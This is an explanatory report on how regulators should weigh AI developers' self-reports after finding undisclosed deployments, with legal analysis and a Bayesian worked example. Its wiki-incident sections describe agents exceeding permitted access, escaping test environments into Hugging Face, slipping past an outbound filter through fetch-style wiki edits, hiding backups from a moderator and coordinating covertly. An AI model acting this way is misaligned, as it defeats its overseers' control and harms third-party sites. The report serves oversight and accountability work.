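# How discovering hidden deployments should change a regulator's trust in self-reported AI safety

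## What regulators know about AI systems and what they must take on trust

Governments that regulate advanced AI learn most of what they know from the companies that build it. In these self-reports, a developer tells the regulator which systems it runs, how it tested them and what has gone wrong. Some self-reports are easy to check. Anyone can try a public chatbot, and journalists and rivals do. But almost nobody outside the company can try a model that only its staff use, so the regulator has little besides the company's word.

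An inspector, a whistleblower or an accident may eventually reveal an AI system that a company never declared. The regulator then has to judge whether the company omitted it deliberately or through confusion, which of the company's other statements to believe, and whether there are more undeclared systems. The regulator also has to respond, knowing that a badly chosen penalty may only teach companies to hide things better. All of this depends on what the company was legally required to disclose. As of December 2026, it must disclose a fair amount about the models it releases but rather little about those it doesn't.

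### What counts as a hidden deployment

A hidden deployment is an AI system in use, inside or outside the firm, that the firm did not disclose to a regulator entitled to know about it. A half-trained model that nobody relies on does not count. Whether a regulator was entitled to know depends on the jurisdiction, the date and sometimes the amount of computing power used to train the system.

One form of hidden deployment is the unreported internal model, which is used only within the company that developed it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) say that a system moves from development to internal deployment when it starts doing real work, such as writing the company's code or analysing its users' behaviour. They note that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permissions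 no customer's version has, such as launching training runs. A regulator who has examined the public version of a model therefore cannot assume that the internal one is equally safe. A model can also be used only internally for a long time. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that OpenAI's GPT-4 was available inside the company for six months before its release.

A firm can also sell a product to customers without registering it as the law requires. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on AI, provides for a database of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment. An unregistered product is the easiest hidden deployment to catch, because its customers can see it. But an amending regulation has postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)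 dates the regulation to 27 July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new starting date for stand-alone systems.

An undisclosed new version is harder to identify. The regulator knows about the model and has a report on it, but the firm has since trained it further or connected it to new tools. The regulator's inventory still looks complete because it lists the model by name. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may have quite different abilities, although no single change looked large enough to report.

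Much secrecy is lawful and falls outside the definition of a hidden deployment. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, allows developers to redact trade secrets from the documents they publish and exempts their reports on internal risk from the state's public records law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A system that the regulator knows about but the public does not is confidential rather than hidden. A system is also not hidden if no reporting rule covers it or if its reporting deadline has not yet passed.

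Another kind of failure is an undisclosed incident, where the regulator knows that the system exists but the firm has kept quiet about something that happened with it, such as the theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that define the model). In practice, a firm that hides a system tends to hide its incidents too, since it can hardly report an accident involving a model it has not admitted to having.

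### Correctness and completeness

Self-reports can fail by being incorrect or incomplete, a distinction that international nuclear inspectors use. A declaration is correct if what the firm declared is true, and complete if the firm declared everything it should have.

Suppose a developer declares eight models, with test results for each, and an auditor finds the developer's engineers using a ninth every day that should also have been declared. A declaration is complete if it lists every system the developer had to declare. This one is incomplete, and no explanation from the developer can change that for the reporting period. Correctness concerns what the developer said about the eight models it listed, and the discovery of a ninth doesn't contradict any of those statements. For example, the developer may have tested its public chatbot honestly and still left its internal coding agent off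 the list.

Some statements need more care because they cover all of a firm's systems at once. Examples are "this inventory is complete," "we test every model before staff use it," and "none of our models can do this." An undeclared model may make any of these false. Supervisors would benefit from identifying such statements early, because they are easy to mistake for statements about only the declared models.

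The discovery can also lower confidence in the eight test reports indirectly, because a firm that hides one system may also misrepresent its test results. The strength of that inference about the firm depends on why the system was missing.

Regulators also have to check the two properties differently. An inspector can test correctness by rerunning the evaluation on a declared model. To test completeness, the inspector has to look for something that is not on the list, without knowing whether it exists.

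### What the European Union requires

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it act. Providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" have the heaviest reporting duties. The Act presumes this status for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that threshold, or of knowing that it will. This is the closest the current rules come to requiring providers to declare that a model exists, and it can apply before release. The Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines since 2 August 2026, though providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

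*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details what providers of the most capable models report to the regulator. The code is optional, and providers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). A company that signs it gives the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, a Safety and Security Framework, a high-level description of how the company manages risk. The company must also submit a much fuller Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company may submit an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days late. A company that deliberately changes a model must update the report before releasing the change.

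The code sets separate deadlines for reporting incidents. The company has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. These duties apply throughout a model's life, so they can cover incidents involving a model the company has never released.

Pistillo, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the arguments for and against applying the EU AI Act to internal use. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union", and nothing in the definition of an AI system excludes internal ones. The argument is less direct for general-purpose models, because Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market. But under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model should count as placed on the market when its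 provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Almost any serious internal deployment involves this step, because a useful internal agent needs tools and permissions. Kwon and Casper follow this argument and conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models in operational use inside companies.

Under the same recital, however, the obligations for models should "in any case not apply" when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission takes the same approach in its guidance. The obligations seem clearly to apply to a model that moderates posts on a public platform. It is much less clear whether they apply to a model that helps researchers design its successor, since the company can say that the work would have gone on without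 it and the Commission can reply that the next product depends on it. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception overrides the integration argument. If so, Kwon and Casper's conclusion is somewhat optimistic. The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

Even if the Act covers an internal system, the company may not have to report it. The code ties the Model Report to market placement, so for a model that only staff use, the AI Office mainly has the general framework. However, Pistillo quotes Measure 7.1 of the code, which requires a Model Report to describe the versions of the model that are on the market "and/or used". A company that reports its public model but leaves out the variant its engineers use has therefore omitted something it undertook to include.

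### What American law requires

SB 53 applies to foundation models (broadly trained models adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. It does not cover models below that threshold, however capable they are. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model.

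California's SB 53 requires less of developers when they use a model internally than when they release it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. SB 53 does not require a list of internal models. To establish a violation, an official who discovered an undisclosed model would have to show that the developer had withheld an assessment summary, that it had broken its own framework by not making an assessment, or that its silence about the model made another statement materially misleading. The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Developers must report a critical safety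 incident within 15 days and state whether it involved internal use.

New York's RAISE Act copies much of this, including the threshold and the definition of "deploy". It is not yet in force. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the duties begin on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is stricter in places. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and will need the state's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement every two years. The act requires this statement to include the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but no information about its models. The new state office may ask for more information in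 the statement and make rules on further reporting, so New York could probably build an inventory of models by regulation.

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), creates no duty of this kind. It directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model", a status that depends on a classified test of the model's ability in cyber operations. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. A company that uses a model only internally and never tells the federal government about it has broken no rule in the order, so the model would not count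 as a hidden deployment under the order, though it might under EU or California law.

### Where internal systems drop out of view

Kwon and Casper compared the European rules, the state rules and a federal bill introduced in September 2025, and found three gaps in how these measures handle internal deployment. They call the gaps scope ambiguity, static compliance criteria and information asymmetry.

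The ambiguity of scope is clearest in the two state laws. Both require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of time or how much the company relies on the output. A company may sincerely believe it is testing a model when a regulator would say it is using it. Some apparent hidden deployments will turn out to be disagreements of this sort, and a regulator who treats them all as concealment will often be wrong.

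Static criteria are a problem because internal systems have no release dates. Public products come in versions that customers want to remain stable for a while, but engineers can change an internal system every day. The European code requires a new assessment when a model changes materially, and the American states require quarterly summaries, but in both cases the company decides which changes are material. A company can therefore end up with a new version it never disclosed, because it can defend each change individually as immaterial.

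Regulators can learn about a released product from user reports, independent research and press coverage even if its maker doesn't cooperate, but an internal system generates none of these. Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in the law, in which the regulator needs information to establish jurisdiction over a system and needs jurisdiction to compel that information. The federal bill, for example, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but only from developers the department already knew to ask. New York will learn from its disclosure statement who the large developers are, but not what they run. California protects certain employees who report concerns, and Kwon and Casper think insiders may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

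Lawmakers could tie legal duties to what an AI system does, for instance whether the company relies on its work, but the regulator would then depend on the company's description of that work. They could instead use a mechanical trigger, such as the total computing power a company uses to run a model. This is easier to verify, but it will sometimes cover harmless systems or miss dangerous ones.

### The undisclosed-models argument

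A very different source, the America First Policy Institute, makes a similar complaint out of concern for national security. The institute is an advocacy body that supports the Trump administration. In *Under the Radar*, it argues that the best AI models in the world are "undisclosed models", which have just finished training and are known only to the developer's staff. It estimates that these models were about two months ahead of the public frontier as of early 2026, and expects the gap to grow.

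In the institute's main example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on 12 June 2026. The controls barred foreign nationals from using them, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Because the controls named only those two models, staff could still have used a stronger successor, and the institute cites reports that one finished training later that month. It makes the same objection to Executive Order 14409, whose access period counts back from a planned release and so never starts for a model that nobody plans to release. It adds that the government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence, a developer that has never released a model. The institute also worries that a foreign state could steal an undisclosed model more capable than anything the government has for defence, and that an employee could misuse one.

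It offers three policies: extending the voluntary framework to undisclosed models, compelling leading companies to give the government access to them, or having companies report regularly on what their best internal models can do. Each would apply to any system that matches or exceeds the company's own best on the classified tests, whatever its stage of development.

The legal reading of the order is sound, and it agrees with what Kwon and Casper found from a different starting point. The evidence about particular models is weaker, since the claim about a successor rests on what the institute calls "some reports". The institute also says little about one limit of the proposed threshold, which is that a model has to be tested before anyone can know it crosses the line, and the developer would have to test any model the government has never heard of. A disclosure duty of this kind would turn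 much secrecy that is now lawful into hidden deployment, but it would not by itself help regulators find hidden deployments.

### Why the evidence has to come from other industries

A supervisor would learn most from past cases in which a regulator's audit exposed a hidden deployment at a leading AI developer and someone tracked what the developer did next. AI regulation is too new to have produced a record of such cases. The Commission could not demand information or access to models before August 2026, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. SB 53 contains no mechanism for independent verification, as Kwon and Casper observe, so the law gives California no auditors to notice an undisclosed model. Confidentiality will also slow public learning, because the annual reports that California's emergency office must publish from 2027 will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about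 incidents.

One or two cases would not be enough to show how often a firm that hides one thing is hiding others, or whether a heavy penalty makes the next firm more candid. That takes evidence from many firms over many years. Bank supervisors and drug regulators have such evidence, because they have spent decades comparing loan books and laboratory records with what firms told them, and have tried both gentle and severe responses. The comparison with AI is imperfect, and AI regulators should worry that concealment may be harder to detect in their field. A concealed bad loan usually ends in a visible default, and a laboratory can test a drug again, but an internal model may leave no trace outside its owner's servers.

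## Working out why the system was not disclosed

A supervisor who finds a ninth model when a developer listed only eight has four explanations to consider. The developer may have believed the rule did not cover the model. Its inventory may be so poor that nobody compiling the list knew about the model. One team may have known that the developer should declare the model but said nothing. Or senior managers may have decided to conceal it.

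These explanations have different implications for the other eight models. A developer with a poor inventory has probably left out other systems too, but its test reports may be honest. If managers ordered the concealment, the same people probably approved the test reports, so the supervisor has reason to doubt those as well. If the developer interpreted a disputed rule as excluding the system, the supervisor has little reason to doubt anything except whether other systems were left out under the same interpretation.

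Five questions help tell the explanations apart. Their order matters somewhat, because a firm cannot wrongly conceal a system it had no duty to declare. The supervisor may also already have the documents needed to answer the early questions, while the later ones require the firm's internal records.

### Was there a clear duty to disclose?

The supervisor should begin with the rule and any guidance as they stood on the reporting date. Training records show whether a model crossed a computing threshold, and the firm's letters to the regulator show whether it ever asked what the rule meant. Internal legal advice is particularly useful if the firm will share it, but its date matters. A memo arguing that a research assistant falls outside the rule is good evidence of a sincere disagreement if it was written before the inspection, but not if it was written a week after.

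A supervisor who reads a clear duty into a vague law will mistake lawful secrecy for deceit. But if supervisors accept every ambiguity as an excuse, firms have a reason to look for ambiguities, and they will find plenty in phrases like "extensively internally".

The duty can be contested even when the firm wrote the rule. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 at least three times that year. The law holds a developer to its own published framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's May 2026 framework commits it to assess each new model for cyber offence, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three in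 each category. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. It evaluated the models under a separate internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control.

OpenAI answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. OpenAI thus treats the newer document as a description of work it already does, while the Midas Project treats it as a promise of a new assessment. OpenAI's answer is reasonable for cyber offence, where it gave Astra its highest rating, "critical", but weak for loss of control if the Preparedness Framework has no such category. A Californian official could narrow the dispute by asking for the internal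 assessments and their dates. If OpenAI assigned tiers and kept them private, the dispute is only about publication. If it never assigned any, it has to show that the newer document did not promise them.

### Was the system material to a safety judgement?

A system is material if knowing about it could have changed one of the regulator's decisions, such as whether to accept a risk assessment or ask for more tests. The regulator can usually determine this from internal capability tests, lists of permissions and usage logs. A model that tidies up meeting notes matters much less than one that can launch training runs.

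The supervisor should judge materiality by what the firm knew at the time, not by how much harm followed, since a dangerous system may happen to cause no damage. The European code of practice partly allows for this. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that its signatories must consider near misses when they reassess their safety frameworks and update their Model Reports, although the AI Act itself never mentions near misses. An event can therefore be material to a firm's risk assessment even if the firm doesn't have to report it.

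A regulator can also infer something about motive from the system's materiality. Developers with poor records tend to miss harmless and dangerous systems alike, so carelessness is a less likely explanation if a developer has listed twenty trivial tools and left out only its most capable agent.

### Who knew, and when?

The supervisor needs to know when the team, the compliance staff, the executive who signed the report and the board each learned of the system. Saying that "the company knew" is usually too vague, because the engineers who ran the system may never have seen the regulator's form, and whoever filled in the form may never have heard of the system. Access logs, support tickets, chat messages and committee minutes can supply the dates. In a letter to OpenAI, for example, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the company learned that its agents (models that act through software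 tools) might be using outside websites to coordinate, and when the board's Safety and Security Committee heard about the breaches.

One of the breaches shows that a firm's staff can know about a problem without its leaders knowing. In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board, and had also seen some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp its significance. An investigator who found only the team's May observations might conclude that management had suppressed a warning, but by OpenAI's account the warning never reached the people in charge.

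The opposite mistake is to clear managers because nothing in their inboxes mentions the system. Managers who would prefer not to know can discourage staff from telling them, so it helps to ask what the firm's rules required staff to escalate and whether anyone tried.

### Did anyone act to keep it from view?

Silence is weak evidence because all four explanations predict it. Deliberate acts are much more informative, such as deleting logs, moving the system to an unlisted account before an inspection, or telling staff not to mention it. Version histories are often the best place to look for them. If a draft inventory contained the model and the final one did not, somebody removed it, and the supervisor can ask that person why.

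Developers use code names and short access lists to protect unreleased models from spies and competitors, and a supervisor new to the industry may mistake this ordinary security for concealment. The supervisor should check whether the restrictions kept out the regulator in particular. If the firm uses the same code name in its confidential filings, it is not hiding the model from the regulator. Legal privilege may protect a lawyer's advice to limit an inquiry, so finding no such advice in the files is only weak evidence that none was given.

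### Did the firm correct the record before or after anyone confronted it?

If a firm corrects its own report before anyone asks, that is good evidence against deliberate concealment. To check whether it did, the supervisor compares the date of the correction with the date the firm learned that someone was asking. Journalists normally request comment before they publish, so a firm can file its correction before a story appears and still be reacting to it. Press-office emails and whistleblower complaints help to establish when the firm found out.

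A firm with a poor inventory of its systems may first learn about one from the inspector, so a late correction does not prove bad faith. A regulator can learn more from how long the firm took to correct its report after discovering the system than from how long ago it made the original omission.

### What separates the four explanations

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
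| Disputed rule | A legal reading written before the discovery, which the firm applied to similar systems too | Staff treated the system as reportable, or the firm raised its reading only afterwards |
| Poor inventory | The firm's internal lists have the same gaps as the one it filed, including harmless systems | A complete internal list |
| Decision by one team | Team messages about whether to report, which never reached compliance staff | Replies from managers, or the same omission by several teams |
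| Concealment directed by management | Instructions from managers, an entry cut from a draft, a false answer to a direct question | Managers corrected the record soon after they learned of the omission |

The easiest test is probably to compare the list the firm filed with its internal lists. A developer that can bill every team for its computing time has some record of what those teams run, and will struggle to argue that it did not know the system existed.

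The reason for not disclosing a system can also change over time. An omission that began as poor record-keeping becomes concealment when a manager learns of it and decides to say nothing. The supervisor should therefore investigate the original omission and the later silence separately.

### OpenAI's German wiki incident

In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a dormant German-language wiki for programmers, and used it to pass messages to each other. OpenAI did not disclose the incident. It was not a hidden deployment, because the agents were working through training or evaluation tasks, but the same questions apply and the evidence is unusually detailed.

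The agents had timed research questions to answer and were supposed to read the web without posting anything. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains how they probably managed to post. OpenAI's filter seems to have blocked most requests that submit data, but some old wiki software accepts edits through requests that normally only fetch a page. The agents first wrote to DseWiki on 24 May, and a moderator began removing the posts on 2 June. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. When the agents noticed the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ".

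The editing stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief burst in early July. On 21 June, the site received its first visits from IP addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco, and the browsing resembled a person's, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

Nobody outside OpenAI seems to have connected the posts with the company until late August. The Nightingale Collective, a group of researchers including Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, then went looking for stray AI agents on the internet. They asked an AI model what kinds of software would accept edits through simple fetch requests, and its answers included old wikis. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and counted roughly 17,000 posts there, plus about a thousand on other sites. About 98.5% of the wiki edits came from Microsoft's Azure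 cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and many of the account names referred to OpenAI. Anyone can rent cloud servers or choose a username, so the visits from OpenAI's network were stronger evidence of a connection. OpenAI confirmed its role on 5 September. Within days, other investigators had found agent messages on more than ten further sites, as Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*.

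### What OpenAI knew and what it said

The visits on 21 June suggest that somebody at OpenAI knew about the wiki by then and could get the agents stopped, but they do not show that any manager knew. The main evidence that managers knew is the Reuters story of 4 September by Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some investigators at the company had wanted to look into a broader pattern of agent activity, and that others, including legal advisers, had resisted.

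*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes the sources as OpenAI employees whom executives had pressured to keep quiet. The Reuters story does not say that the sources were employees or that anyone pressured them. The difference matters because an instruction to stay silent would be evidence of concealment directed by management, while a disagreement about the scope of an investigation might not be.

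OpenAI told Reuters that claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation were false. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. In its statement of 5 September, it said that it had historically treated misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as a research question and reported it in publications such as system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. It argued that neither it nor the industry had a clear standard for reporting such incidents. Nolan notes that OpenAI did not say in the statement what it had known or when. Four days after the statement, Reuters asked why the company had kept quiet for months, but got no answer.

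The disputed-rule explanation has real support. OpenAI had signed the European code, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (2026) concludes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's incident categories. Hennis finds it similarly hard to fit the case to the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project and is not sympathetic to OpenAI, told Nolan that the American transparency laws would not have covered these events either. OpenAI had also disclosed the general behaviour, though not the wiki itself, in its August post on Hugging Face. The post describes agents leaving messages for each other in outside systems during training, and gives an invented but "highly representative" example in which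 they encode answers in web addresses.

This explains the silence in June much better than that in late August. By then the Hugging Face breach had shown where unauthorised communication between agents could lead, and Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress had asked, in a letter of 10 August, how many times OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access from training or evaluation environments. Casar (2026), the follow-up letter, complains that the company's reply of 31 August acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but did not describe or count them. The footnote may refer only to the message board on OpenAI's own servers, which the company had already made public. A full answer should still have covered the wiki, and if the Reuters sources are right, officials probably knew about it by then.

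Managers approve letters to Congress, so an incomplete answer to a direct question usually suggests that management was responsible for the omission. Here it deserves only moderate weight, because evasive replies to Congress may be common. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a similar letter and also failed to say how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits.

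Willison cannot see why OpenAI would cover something up when the evidence was on dozens of public websites. This is a good argument against an elaborate cover-up, and Reuters did not report any attempt by OpenAI to remove the pages. It is less convincing against the possibility that OpenAI just decided to wait, because the moderator had already deleted many of the posts and the outside review of the Hugging Face breach was not looking at earlier incidents from training. METR (2026) says that review focused mostly on 7 to 13 July.

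### The report to the European Commission

On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki. It would not say when the report had arrived, and Hennis notes that the Commission did not name the legal provision. The filing does not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to report, because under the code reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a cautious company may report more than it must.

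The filing date would be more revealing. If OpenAI filed in late June, it told a regulator promptly and withheld the information only from the public, so the Commission has no reason to trust it less. If it filed on 5 September, it was correcting the record after Reuters had exposed the omission. A filing on 3 September would have come before the story but probably after OpenAI had been confronted, since it was already disputing some of the researchers' material that day.

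On the public evidence, the most likely explanation is that a team found the agents in June, stopped them and treated the matter as a research finding that no rule required it to report, and that more senior people later learned of it and chose not to say anything yet. The evidence about the senior people comes mostly from anonymous sources, and it does not establish that anyone meant to deceive a regulator. The Commission can judge this better because it knows when the report arrived and can ask for OpenAI's internal messages from 21 June onwards.

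If OpenAI fails to disclose a similar incident in future, the reason should be easier to work out. On 16 September the company published a voluntary framework for reporting misalignment, together with six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Employees who think the company should disclose an incident can appeal to senior leadership if their colleagues overrule them. Such an appeal would probably leave a dated record of what senior leaders knew. The framework will also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it had no standard to follow. However, complex cases involving third parties go on a slower track, and the wiki incident might well have been one of them.

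## Calculating how much confidence to withdraw

Investigations into a missing system often end without a confession. The supervisor may then think carelessness more likely than concealment but be unable to rule out either, and must still decide how far to believe the developer's other claims. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, can help. It combines the probability the supervisor gave each explanation before the discovery (the prior) with how likely the discovery would be if that explanation were true, and gives a revised probability (the posterior).

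Calculating how much confidence to withdraw requires numbers that nobody has measured for AI developers. The calculation is still worth doing because a regulator who calls a firm "untrustworthy" is making several assumptions at once, and working through the numbers shows which of them matter.

### A worked example

The developer Larkfield and all the numbers about it are invented. Larkfield declared eight models to its regulator, with a test report for each. Before any audit, the regulator thinks there is a 70% chance that Larkfield is candid, a 25% chance that it is careless and a 5% chance that it is concealing things. These three types simplify the four explanations for an omission. A candid firm omits a system only through an honest mistake or a disputed rule, a careless firm has a poor inventory, and a concealing firm has people who decide to hide things.

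The supervisor then estimates that an audit would find an undisclosed system at 2% of candid firms, 20% of careless ones and 40% of concealing ones. The figure for concealing firms is no higher because such a firm may not have a hidden system when it is audited, and if it does, it will try to keep the auditors from finding it.

The audit finds a ninth model. For each hypothesis, the supervisor multiplies the prior by the chance of a find if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the sum of these products, 8.4%, to get the posterior.

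| Type of firm | Prior | Chance of a find | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70% | 2% | 1.4% | 17% |
| Careless | 25% | 20% | 5.0% | 60% |
| Concealing | 5% | 40% | 2.0% | 24% |

(The posteriors add up to 101% because of rounding.) Concealment is now almost five times as likely as before, but carelessness is still the most likely explanation. A supervisor who concluded that Larkfield was concealing things would have about a three-in-four chance of being wrong.

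The reason is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. An audit is 20 times as likely to find something at a concealing firm as at a candid one, so the ninth model is strong evidence that Larkfield is not candid. But an audit is only twice as likely to find something at a concealing firm as at a careless one, so the ninth model does little to show whether Larkfield is concealing or careless.

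The supervisor also wants to know how likely Larkfield's other claims are to be false, such as those in its test report on the third model. Suppose that 3% of such claims are false at candid firms, 10% at careless firms and 40% at concealing firms. Weighting these rates by the priors gives a 6.6% chance, before the audit, that a given claim is false. Using the posteriors instead raises the chance to 16%. This figure applies to claims that the ninth model does not directly contradict, which excludes the false claim that the inventory was complete.

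The chance that a given one of Larkfield's eight test reports is false rises from 6.6% to 16%. If errors occur independently within each type of firm, the chance that at least one of the eight is false rises from 34% to 61%.

Now suppose investigators find a message that seems to be an instruction to staff to remove the ninth model from a draft inventory. The supervisor estimates that such evidence would turn up in 1% of these cases at candid firms, 5% at careless firms and 60% at concealing firms. The first two figures are above zero because investigators sometimes misread innocent messages. Applying Bayes' rule again, with the earlier posteriors as the new priors, gives an 82% chance that Larkfield is a concealing firm and a 35% chance that a given claim is false.

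If investigators look equally hard and find nothing of the kind, the chance that a given claim is false falls from 16% to 12%. It stays above the earlier 6.6% because Larkfield then looks careless rather than deceptive, and careless firms make more false claims than candid ones.

A supervisor can keep adding evidence in this way, but only if each item is new. If three employees all heard about the message from the same colleague, their accounts are one piece of evidence, and counting them separately would make concealment look far more certain than it is. The supervisor also can't use the 2%, 20% and 40% if a whistleblower told the auditors which server to look at, because auditors with directions can find a system however well the firm hid it. In that case, the supervisor would have to estimate how often each type of firm has both a hidden system and an employee willing to report it.

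### Which numbers matter most

The table below changes one input at a time and shows the probability that a given claim is false after the audit finds the ninth model, but before any evidence of deliberate hiding. With the original inputs, that probability is 16%. Where another prior changes, the prior for candid firms also changes to keep the total at 100%.

| Input | Original value | Result if halved | Result if doubled |
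|---|---|---|---|
| False claims at concealing firms | 40% | 11% | 26% |
| False claims at careless firms | 10% | 13% | 22% |
| Prior for concealing | 5% | 13% | 21% |
| Chance of a find at concealing firms | 40% | 13% | 21% |
| Chance of a find at careless firms | 20% | 19% | 14% |
| Prior for careless | 25% | 18% | 14% |
| Chance of a find at candid firms | 2% | 17% | 14% |
| False claims at candid firms | 3% | 16% | 16% |

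The result depends most on how often a concealing firm's other claims are false. This rate is also the hardest input to estimate, because such a firm tries to stop anyone from counting its false claims. The rate for careless firms matters nearly as much, since Larkfield is probably careless, and a regulator can measure that rate by rerunning a sample of tests at firms with poor records.

Discovering a hidden deployment is less alarming if careless firms are more common, because carelessness is the main alternative explanation to concealment. The discovery is also weaker evidence of concealment if concealing firms hide their systems better. Auditors will then catch mostly careless firms, so a regulator that judges the industry by those cases may underestimate how much deliberate concealment there is.

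### How many systems are still hidden

Finding the ninth model also makes it more likely that there is a tenth. To estimate how many systems are still hidden, the supervisor needs the detection probability, *d*, which is the chance that an audit finds a hidden system if there is one. The supervisor also needs a prior for the rate of hidden systems, which is the average number at firms like Larkfield.

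Statisticians often describe counts of this kind with a Poisson distribution, which suits events that happen independently of each other. They describe their uncertainty about its rate with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters, *a* and *b*. The average rate is *a* divided by *b*, and a larger *b* means the supervisor is more confident in that average. Choosing these parameters is like assuming the supervisor has already seen *a* hidden systems in *b* perfect audits.

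This makes the update easy. If an audit finds *k* hidden systems, the supervisor adds *k* to *a* and *d* to *b*, which gives a new average rate of (*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *d*). The audit misses each hidden system with probability 1 − *d*, so:

expected number still hidden = (1 − *d*)(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *d*)

With *a* = 0.5, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0.3, the supervisor expects Larkfield to have 0.5 hidden systems on average before the audit. If the audit finds nothing, the expected number still hidden is 0.27, and the chance that at least one exists is 19%. If it finds one, the expected number still hidden is 0.81, and the chance that at least one more exists is 48%. So after finding one hidden system, the supervisor should expect more to remain than it expected in total before the audit. The find is evidence that Larkfield tends to hide systems, and this outweighs having one fewer left to find.

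The estimate depends heavily on the prior, which lowers it to account for a single find being partly luck. Without the prior, a supervisor might reason that an audit with a 30% detection probability finds about one system in every 3.3, and so conclude that 2.3 are still hidden. A prior with *a* = 5 and *b* = 10 has the same average but reflects much more confidence. With that prior, the expected number of systems still hidden is 0.41 after one find and 0.34 after a clean audit. Hardly any AI regulator has done enough audits to justify that much confidence.

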